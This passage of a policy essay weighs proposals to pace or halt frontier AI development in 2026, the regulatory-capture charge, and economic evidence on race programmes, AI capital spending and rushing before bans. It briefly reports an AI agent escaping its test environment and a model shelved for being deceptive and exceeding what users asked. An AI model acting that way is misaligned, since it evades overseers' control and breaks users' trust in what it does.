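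Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. These measures show that a company can slow down somewhat on its own. But the voluntary wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, which is roughly what one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma.

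Amodei's support for a government power to block training brings him closer to the supporters of a halt than his words suggest. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models to users, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". By November Amodei was willing to let it stop training as well. A government with that power could impose a moratorium on one company or several. Amodei would still let development continue unless the government found an unacceptable risk, whereas the signatories of the 2025 statement would forbid it until scientists and the public were satisfied.

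Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

All three are reasons to think a pause undesirable, but the first applies mainly to a pause by democracies alone. It counts against MIRI's treaty, which would also bind China, only if China could cheat without being caught. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety, so he cannot think such agreements hopeless. His real disagreement with MIRI is over whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the answer, because a year without new medicines is a large sacrifice unless it prevents a probable catastrophe.

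Amodei also addresses the worry that slower American companies would let China catch up. He argues that the United States should slow China down at the same time by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, denying Chinese developers remote access to data centres, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and stopping distillation. If these measures delay China as much as pacing delays the American companies, the lead stays the same. But Amodei also wants China's cooperation, and a government whose chip supply the United States is trying to cut off may not want to cooperate.

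### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. They argue that keeping people in control of their own future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Altman and Brockman propose two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold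 according to whether people can still monitor what the models do.

Unlike Amodei, they leave out most of what would make the proposal a rule. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards before each step would restrain companies if someone enforced it. But the proposal specifies neither a first limit nor an enforcer, so any company could endorse it and carry on as before.

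But OpenAI also plans to build the kind of system that the employees' statement warned about. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* gave the company's first goal as navigating the next period of progress "by building an automated AI researcher". OpenAI wants to use this system to work on safety and to find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. MIRI's treaty would probably forbid such a system, and Amodei's law would slow its use.

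Altman and Brockman offer some evidence that they are sincere. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. They want shared rules because cautious companies fall behind without them.

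### The case against restraint

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis argued that a ban on dangerous AI would fail because no government could verify that others were obeying it. A country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage, so the ban would restrain only honest countries. McGinnis instead wanted the United States to fund research into safe AI so that it would arrive before the dangerous kind.

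This was a strong argument in 2010, when AI research needed little more than ordinary computers. Frontier developers in 2026 train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. The argument has weakened less against a ban on research, which MIRI also wants, because a new algorithm takes up no space. McGinnis wrote as an academic rather than for a company, although his alternative would have meant more public money for research.

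A simpler argument, familiar from the fight over SB 1047, is that restraint would hand the lead to China, because American law binds only American companies. David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar, has argued similarly. In January 2026 he warned against excessive regulation by the US states and said "I worry that we could lose the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). He cited Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres as an example of the pessimism he feared.

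In June, days after the export controls on Anthropic, Sacks objected that restricting access to America's most advanced models could undercut the president's strategy for winning the race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a split among supporters of AI over whether national security matters more than keeping American companies ahead. Sacks saw the controls as a mistake that the government should not repeat, while Krueger took them as proof that a government could restrain AI.

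The argument about China is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against a short delay. If the American companies are a year ahead, a three-month delay leaves them nine months ahead, and probably more if Arbel and Tokson are right that the leaders' advances leak to their followers. The argument also assumes that China would continue at full speed, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

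It also does not apply to an agreement that China joins. Someone who opposes such an agreement has to show either that China would cheat undetected, which is McGinnis's argument, or that AI is safe enough that a halt would be a waste.

Other opponents of restraint predict that governments will not restrain their own companies during a race, whether or not they should. Recent politics gives this prediction some support. After the companies' appeals in September, neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan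 was more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen how inaction has hurt them and may be willing to work with the Democrats.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In his best-known objection, Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation in August, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reported that he repeated it against the November plan.

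Anthropic would gain a good deal from a limit on how fast the whole industry may advance. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the commercial race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. Amodei's September essay even presents this as an advantage, promising that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

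The cost of regulation can also protect big companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Amodei's proposals reduce this problem by applying only to frontier models, which most startups do not build. But they would still burden the few companies trying to reach the frontier, which are the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear.

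OpenAI's interests are a little different. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, and a ceiling on capability helps a company in second place, because the leader reaches the ceiling first and has to wait. The employees would also gain if they own shares in companies that the rules protect.

But regulatory capture does not fully explain these proposals. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to invite outsiders to watch its own staff at work, or to let the government stop its own training runs. A rule can also be profitable for Anthropic and still reduce the risk. The charge of capture is a good reason not to let the companies write the details, as Karpf, a critic of industry self-regulation, concludes. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but also does not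 want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sacks draws the opposite conclusion. In September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). In his view, if they are worried, they should slow down and ask for nothing in return. He would discipline them through product liability instead of a system of official approvals, so that companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

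Sacks is right that each company can slow down by itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. But they cannot easily agree to slow down together, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. That is probably part of what Amodei meant when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Liability is also limited, because it deters a company only up to the value of what the company owns. It works well for a faulty product but badly for a disaster that causes damage worth many times the company's assets.

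Opponents of regulation also have interests. The Trichordist, a blog hostile to Sacks, reported that The New York Times headlined its investigation of him "Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". The blog compares him to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who it claims had similar influence under President Biden. On that view, an industry can capture a government by keeping rules out as well as by writing them. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. Nvidia makes its money from chips that a halt would make less valuable and that export controls keep out of China.

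### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster cures. Others are about facts.

Krueger and Amodei seem to disagree about what the law already allows. Krueger treats the controls on Anthropic as proof of what a government can do, while Amodei asks Congress for a power to block training, which suggests he does not think the government clearly has one. Both could be right if existing law lets the government control where a model goes but not whether a company builds it.

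People also disagree about whether a halt could be enforced. McGinnis thought cheating would go undetected, but MIRI's researchers think inspectors could catch it by tracking chips. Amodei's speed limit may be harder to check than a halt, because inspectors would have to know which model the engineers are using and for what, not just whether a large training run is taking place.

The cadets at West Point thought a government would not use its powers while a rival was still competing. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are unwilling today, but expect this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would destroy the winner too. If they are right, a government that recognises an AI race will want its companies to hurry if it sees only a prize, but will have a reason to stop them if it also sees a danger to itself.

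## Evidence on government race programmes and private research spending

A government that sees a technology as a prize usually funds it. Economists have studied how companies responded when governments funded defence research and the race to the Moon. Both cases predate modern AI, but they provide measurements, which are mostly missing from the debate over talk of an AI race.

### Defence research

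Public money can reduce private research spending (crowding out) or increase it (crowding in). Private spending falls if public money replaces work that companies would have paid for themselves, or if government projects use up the engineers that companies need. It can rise because a laboratory built for a government contract also serves commercial projects, because the contract brings cash to a company that could not borrow, or because one company's discoveries help others in its industry.

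Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is larger. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009, and about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. They counted as private only research that companies paid for themselves, so a grant could not automatically raise the private total.

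Governments choose which industries get research money, which makes its effect hard to measure. Subsidies will look less effective than they are if they go to struggling industries, and more effective if they go to thriving ones. Moretti and colleagues avoided this problem by using defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars and elections. They used the country's total defence research budget and each industry's usual share of it to predict how much each industry would receive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the American budget rose, which meant much more money for aerospace but little more for textiles. If private research then grew more in aerospace than in textiles, allowing for trends in the same industries abroad, public money was the likely cause.

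In simplified form, their equation is

ln R(t) = α ln S(t − 1) + controls

where R is private research spending in an industry and S is government-funded research done by companies in that industry a year earlier. The number α is an elasticity, the percentage change in R that follows a one per cent change in S. If α is negative, public money crowds out private research.

The preferred industry-level estimate of α is 0.518, so 10 per cent more public funding leads to about 5 per cent more private spending the next year. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, but excludes zero. For individual French firms the estimate is only 0.119, and the evidence that it differs from zero is weak. The industry estimate may be higher partly because it also includes firms that received no subsidy but learned from those that did.

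The French estimate means that each extra euro of public funding brought 85 cents of private research. The OECD estimate works out at six dollars of private research for every public dollar. That figure is so high because the same percentage increase in private research is worth far more money in an industry where companies already pay for most of it. In American aerospace, where the government paid for nearly half of the research, $3.0 billion of defence research brought in $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar.

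AI is at the other extreme, with a tiny public share of research spending. Suppose a government paid for $5 billion of AI research and companies for $400 billion. A 10 per cent increase in public funding would cost $0.5 billion, and an elasticity of 0.518 would imply another $20 billion from the companies, which is not believable. The study is good evidence that public research money tends to attract private money, but its percentages cannot be applied to AI.

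Companies might also have spent more on research after 2001 because they expected to sell more warplanes. Moretti and colleagues found that military purchases and wages unrelated to research did not predict private research, although they could not rule this explanation out completely. The explanation would hardly weaken Tomasik's claim, since the prospect of government orders is one way recognition could speed companies up.

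Moretti and colleagues also found that when one country's government funded more research in an industry, companies in the same industry in other countries usually spent more too. Foreign companies may have been trying to keep up. Moretti and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that governments may fund more basic research or require companies to publish their findings, and foreign companies can then use the results. China is not in the data, but if the result held there, an American programme would also speed up some of the Chinese companies it was meant to beat.

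The study measures research spending, not how soon projects finish. If the supply of skilled researchers is fixed, extra money only raises their pay without producing more research. In the simple correlations, the number of research workers rose by more than their pay, which suggests that more research was done. The estimates that isolate the effect of defence money were mostly too imprecise to confirm this.

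### The space race

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied a government that declared a race and paid for it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States created NASA the next year, and in 1961 President Kennedy promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices. Private contractors did most of the work, and their workforce on NASA projects grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

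NASA chose the most capable companies, which might have grown anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to list the technologies that a space programme needed. Because the list came from the Soviet programme, it did not depend on NASA's choices. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties had already specialised in these technologies. Using data from 1947 to 1992, they compared how these industries grew before and after the race began.

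In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that industries that received NASA money grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Each dollar NASA spent added only about 30 cents of output, and the recipients became larger without becoming much more productive. A 2023 draft of the study put the added output at $1.60 per dollar, so the size of the effect depends on the method. The study leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing.

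These results give little support to the idea that a moonshot will enrich the whole economy, but Tomasik's claim requires only that the targeted technology arrive sooner. Kantor said that the programme assembled existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". This is probably the closest either study comes to directly supporting the claim, but it is his interpretation, and the study does not estimate how many years the programme saved.

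The comparison with AI is weak in one important way, because AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers besides governments. Only a government would have paid for a Moon landing in the 1960s, so contractors had no reason to build Saturn rockets without NASA.

### The human genome

Competition from a private company sped up the government's effort in the race to sequence the human genome. The United States and its partners began the public Human Genome Project in 1990, expecting it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

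Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity paying for the British part of the project, increased its funding. That autumn the American agencies moved the project's target completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's target date to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

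Competition from Celera was not the only reason sequencing sped up. Perkin-Elmer sold its new sequencing machines to both sides, so both would have gone faster even without a race. Celera relied on data that the public project released for free, but official interest reduced what the company could hope to earn. When President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said in March 2000 that raw genome data should be freely available to scientists, Celera's shares fell sharply.

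When a public programme and private companies speed up together, the government did not necessarily start the acceleration. In AI, the companies' building boom was well under way before the largest official programmes began.

### Official steps and AI spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft dominate capital spending in AI, the money companies put into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* puts their total for 2025 at $410 billion. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that, by the end of October 2026, they planned to spend $720–740 billion that year.

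The table lists these plans, and earlier totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, alongside the main official steps. Totals for the same year differ by a few per cent between sources, mainly because only some include leased equipment.

| Year | Capital spending | Change | Official steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $131bn | +35% | |
| 2022 | $159bn | +21% | US subsidies for chip factories (August); US limits on chip exports to China (October) |
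| 2023 | $154bn | −3% | Tighter US limits on chip exports (October) |
| 2024 | $241bn | +56% | US national security memorandum on AI (October) |
| 2025 | $416bn | +73% | Chinese state AI fund (January); US AI Action Plan (July); China's AI+ Initiative (August); US Genesis Mission (November) |
| 2026 | $720–740bn (planned) | +73% to +78% | White House accord with AI companies (September) |

Unlike NASA's budget, the American steps of 2025 offered companies permits, data and political support more than money. The Action Plan consists mostly of instructions and recommendations to government agencies. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The order compared the mission's ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but a president cannot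 provide new money by executive order. The two studies of public research spending therefore have little bearing on these steps.

Private spending is also much larger than NASA's ever was. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 per cent of national output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 per cent between 2009 and 2024. The increase alone is larger than NASA's peak share of about 0.7 per cent.

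The evidence from China is more suggestive. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. A week later Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Beijing had punished technology companies for years, so a public sign of favour may well have made a large investment feel safer. But DeepSeek had released R1 only a month earlier, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to hurry.

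### Did spending leave its earlier path?

Percentage growth is a better test than dollar growth of whether spending sped up after the government declared a race. Spending rose by $175 billion in 2025 and should rise by more than $300 billion in 2026, but spending that grows by the same percentage every year also adds more dollars each year.

*Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that spending by the four companies and Oracle has grown by about 70 per cent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI extended this trend to predict spending of $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Spending was less than one per cent above the predicted amount two quarters after the Action Plan and one quarter after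 the Genesis Mission.

By the autumn, spending had moved somewhat above its earlier trend. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier and about 8 per cent more than 70 per cent growth would have given. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts five companies' spending for the year at up to $828 billion, also about 8 per cent above Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion. Part of the difference comes from higher prices, which do not speed up development. Microsoft alone attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips.

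Computing power shows even less sign of a jump. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew fastest in the surge of 2023, before the Action Plan, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

This test has two weaknesses. First, Epoch AI fitted its trend to data that include 2025, so if the government's first steps that year raised spending, the trend already includes some of that increase. Second, data centres take years to build. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* notes that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's launch to materially speed up construction, despite an internal emergency. Any effect on spending from faster permits granted in late 2025 might not show up until 2027.

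Klein also sees an especially rapid increase in American investment since the end of 2024, and the timing fits President Trump's return to office. But his figures cover only investment in the United States. If government pressure persuaded companies to build in Texas instead of abroad, American investment would rise even if they built no more in total.

Spending growth changed differently across companies, which suggests that they were not all responding to Washington. Microsoft's growth slowed from 83 per cent in 2024 to 56 per cent in 2025, the year of the Action Plan, while Meta's rose from 40 to 84 per cent. Microsoft had slowed its building in late 2024 while it renegotiated its partnership with OpenAI. Alphabet raised its planned spending for 2025 from $75 billion to $85 billion on 23 July, the day the White House published the Action Plan. Its executives had presumably chosen the figure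 before they read the plan, and they attributed the increase to demand for cloud services.

### Customers and investors

Customer demand explains much of the growth. An analyst quoted by CIO Dive dates the surge to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Google's cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 81.8 per cent higher than a year earlier. S&P Global (2026) attributes the increase to companies buying AI computing and software. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's cloud business had a backlog of $462 billion, nearly double the previous quarter's. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence to investors, found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October.

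Executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about customers rather than geopolitics, so their explanations are not conclusive. Some of the demand also comes from Google itself, which needs computing power to train its own models. But signed orders on this scale make it hard to dismiss customer demand as an excuse for the spending.

In the first years of the boom, the companies could pay for most of it from their own earnings, but that is ending. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70 per cent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 per cent. On these trends, spending overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, after which the companies must use savings, borrow or sell shares. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in.

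Investors will therefore have more influence over the pace. A government could affect them indirectly, because lenders may assume that Washington would prevent the collapse of a company it considers vital to national security. This could work without any official programme spending money, and it would not appear in the spending figures. But investors were nervous in October despite the government's enthusiasm, and fears about AI spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies.

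Supply also limits how much developers can build. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because its suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Where chips or buildings are scarce, a subsidy mostly raises their price.

### The calls to slow down

In the simple version of Tomasik's claim, governments become excited about a race and companies follow. The roles were nearly reversed in September 2026, when Amodei and the heads of the other leading companies called for a slower pace. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described this as a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing to accelerate. Two days after Amodei's appeal, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

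These companies evidently did not need the president's encouragement to go fast, and they wanted to go slower despite his enthusiasm. But spending kept rising. At the end of October, the four big spenders told investors to expect larger budgets in 2027, and Fitzgerald thought a combined trillion dollars likely unless "pacing" intervened. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending has been quadrupling each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The companies' behaviour fits the prisoner's dilemma they describe better than a response to the government.

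### How much credit governments deserve

The spending data suggest that official race programmes have contributed little to the speed-up so far. Spending in 2026 is 8 per cent above the trend Epoch AI fitted. If growth would otherwise have continued at 70 per cent, the government can have added no more than that 8 per cent since the trend was fitted. Higher memory prices and stronger demand also account for some of the excess, so the government's part is probably a few per cent at most.

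The total effect of government could be larger, because growth of 70 per cent a year might not have continued without help. Such growth usually slows when electricity, cash or suitable land runs short, and the government may have delayed that slowdown. In July 2025, for example, Congress let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income immediately. That left them more cash to build with, although the tax break covered many industries and was not a race programme. If lighter regulation prevented a slowdown, that effect would not be visible in a steady growth trend either.

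Records of individual data centres would reduce the uncertainty most. For each one, researchers would need the dates when the company applied for permits, obtained a power connection and began construction. They could then compare projects that received faster federal approval with similar projects that did not. Figures for each developer's government revenue would also help. Researchers would also need the dates of frontier developers' training runs and releases, because Goldman Sachs warns that the usual spending total overstates AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion and understates it worldwide by a similar amount.

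## Would developers rush to finish before a ban?

In his essay, Tomasik suggests that possible moratoria might make up for faster private development. But a company that expects a moratorium has a reason to finish its model before the moratorium begins. Economists call it an anticipation effect when people respond to an expected rule before it is in force. If the effect is strong, the prospect of a moratorium adds to the acceleration that the moratorium was supposed to offset.

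### When rushing pays

Suppose a finished model is worth V to its developer. Finishing early costs an extra C, perhaps because the developer pays more for chips. A ban takes effect before the normal completion date with probability p. Under the ban, a finished model keeps a share g of its value and an unfinished one is worth nothing.

A developer that keeps to its normal pace gets V only if no ban arrives, so it can expect (1 − p)V. A developer that rushes has a finished model either way. It gets V without a ban and gV with one, and it pays C in both cases, so it can expect (1 − p)V + pgV − C. The difference between the two amounts is pgV − C, which means that rushing pays when

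p × g × V > C

If a model is worth $10 billion and rushing costs $1 billion, rushing pays once the chance of a ban exceeds 10 per cent, provided a finished model keeps its full value under the ban (g = 1). If it keeps only a fifth of its value (g = 0.2), the chance has to exceed 50 per cent.

The size of g depends on what the government bans. If it bans only training, g could be above 1, because nobody could train a better model to replace one finished before the ban. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so a company that finished a model just before the treaty took effect might own one of the best models in the world for years.

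An unfinished model may also have some value under a ban, for example if the ban is temporary. If that value is A, the condition becomes p × (gV − A) > C. The table applies this to the same $10 billion model, assuming a six-month delay would reduce its value by a fifth.

| Kind of ban | Finished model is worth | Unfinished model is worth | Rushing pays if the chance of a ban exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
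| Training only | $10bn | $0 | 10% |
| Training only, and finished models gain from the lack of newer rivals | $15bn | $0 | 7% |
| Training, with tight limits on finished models | $2bn | $0 | 50% |
| Training, and finished models must shut down | $0 | $0 | Never |
| Training only, for six months | $10bn | $8bn | 50% |

These figures assume that a company which rushes always finishes before the ban. If it succeeds only half the time, the thresholds double. The figures also leave out everyone else's losses. A company that rushes may test its model less carefully, and most of the harm from a resulting disaster would fall on other people. Rushing can therefore benefit the company even when it harms society overall.

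The condition also applies only to work that a company can finish in time. Suppose a data centre costs $6 billion, takes three years to build and would be worth $10 billion when finished, or nothing if a ban came first. The company would expect to lose money by building it if the chance of a ban within three years were above 40 per cent. An expected ban may therefore speed up work on models that are nearly finished and discourage projects further from completion.

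### What it costs to remove the motive

A government could restrict finished models as well as training. This would harm people who already rely on those models, such as a hospital that has built one into its work. A narrower rule would exempt models already in use when the government announced the ban and restrict only those finished later. Companies would then argue about when a model was finished, since they keep improving models after release. Neither rule would have much effect on a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies.

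A ban that arrives without notice, as the export controls on Anthropic did in June 2026, leaves developers no time to rush. But officials who keep a rule secret can't ask outsiders to check it for mistakes, and companies can't wind down their work in an orderly way. A second surprise ban would also work less well, because companies that have seen one sudden order will expect another. A treaty with China could hardly be a surprise, because it would take months to negotiate.

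To raise the threshold in the example from 10 to 50 per cent, the government would have to promise $8 billion in compensation for one unfinished model, and the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate the model's value. A short moratorium is much cheaper, but it gives safety researchers only a few months, and companies could use that time to stockpile chips for when it ends.

### Woodpeckers and wetlands

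Forestry provides some of the best measurements of people acting before a rule reaches them. The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage land where a protected species lives. One such species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old. In the 1980s a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, which could mean giving up to $200,000 worth of timber. But an owner whose land had no woodpeckers could legally cut the trees before any arrived.

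Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this. They used surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990, and estimated each owner's risk of regulation from the number of woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 or 15 miles. They accounted for the trees' age, species and value. Their condition for early cutting has the same form as the one above, with p replaced by the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land and officials find them.

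Owners with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 per cent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during the study, compared with 50.9 per cent for owners with 171 colonies within that distance. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years younger, on average, than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. One such owner, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees at 40 years instead of 80. The results were statistically significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5, perhaps because some of the nearest plots were already restricted.

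They estimated that early cutting destroyed 5,000 to 15,000 acres of mature pine, which might have housed 25 to 76 colonies. They could not tell whether the Act harmed the woodpecker overall, because it also protected trees where the birds already lived.

Conditions favoured rushing about as strongly as they could. Timber keeps its full value once the owner has cut it, so g is 1. Cutting early also cost little, since a purely commercial owner would cut southern pine at 30 to 35 years anyway. Yet the owners most exposed to regulation were only about seven percentage points more likely to cut. Many of them may have thought regulation unlikely, but the result is still a reason not to assume that everyone rushes when they stand to gain from it.

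Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, studied the same woodpecker and also found that owners near its habitat were more likely to cut. But Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. In the meantime, officials had roughly halved the acreage that each colony required, and in 1995 they introduced the Safe Harbor programme, which promises no further restrictions to owners who protect the woodpeckers they already have. Both changes reduced what an owner could lose by waiting, so they may explain the difference, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

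Under a safe harbour for AI, the government would promise developers who accept limits now that it will not tighten them later. This would be much riskier than the promise about woodpeckers, because the government would give up the power to respond to dangers that nobody has yet seen.

People seem to react much more strongly when they know a rule is coming. In the spring of 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. A woodpecker might never arrive, but when a proposal is published, all owners learn at the same time that they have little time left. The woodpecker later caused a similar rush in one North Carolina city, which issued 368 timber-cutting permits in less than a year, largely because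 landowners feared federal rules, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*.

### The green paradox

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a similar argument about fossil fuels and called it the green paradox. If the owners of oil fields expect climate policy to reduce demand in future, they will sell more oil now. The price falls, people burn more oil, and the expected policy increases emissions in the short run.

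*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, an American climate bill that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010 but never passed. A prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass, gave a daily estimate of its chances. When those chances rose, the price of oil futures (contracts to buy oil at a later date) fell, as Sinn's theory predicts. From the size of the fall, Norman and Schlenker calculated that passing the bill would have raised the world's oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 per cent.

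Daily data make it less likely that a slow change in the oil market explains the result, but the increase in consumption is inferred from prices rather than observed. Oil is also easier to rush than AI, because the owner of an oil field already has the product and only has to pump it faster. An AI developer still has to solve research problems that money may not speed up.

Research on companies' investment is a closer match. In *Financing and the Green Paradox*, Albuquerque, Kruttli and colleagues (2024) studied polluting companies that expected climate regulation to make borrowing more expensive. They used the Waxman-Markey bill and the Paris climate agreement as events that changed the likelihood of regulation, and found that the most exposed companies invested more beforehand. After Paris, these companies also emitted more. The effects were stronger in companies with less steady cash flow,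 which presumably had more reason to worry about needing a loan later. AI developers also increasingly depend on outside money, so they might borrow and build early if they thought a coming law would deter lenders.

### Chips before export controls

Chips and chipmaking machines that reach China before an export control takes effect still work afterwards, so buyers have good reason to hurry. In 2023 the Dutch government announced new licence requirements for some of ASML's chip-printing machines, but ASML could continue many of its deliveries until the end of the year. China's share of the company's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 46 per cent in the third, according to its quarterly results. Stockpiling was probably only part of the reason, because ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier.

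In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $4 billion of the chips were due in 2024. The United States tightened its controls in October 2023, and much of the order therefore came too late. Companies can evidently expect a restriction and still misjudge how soon it will arrive.

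### The two delays of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, as calls for new AI laws grew, the two leading American developers both announced delays.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

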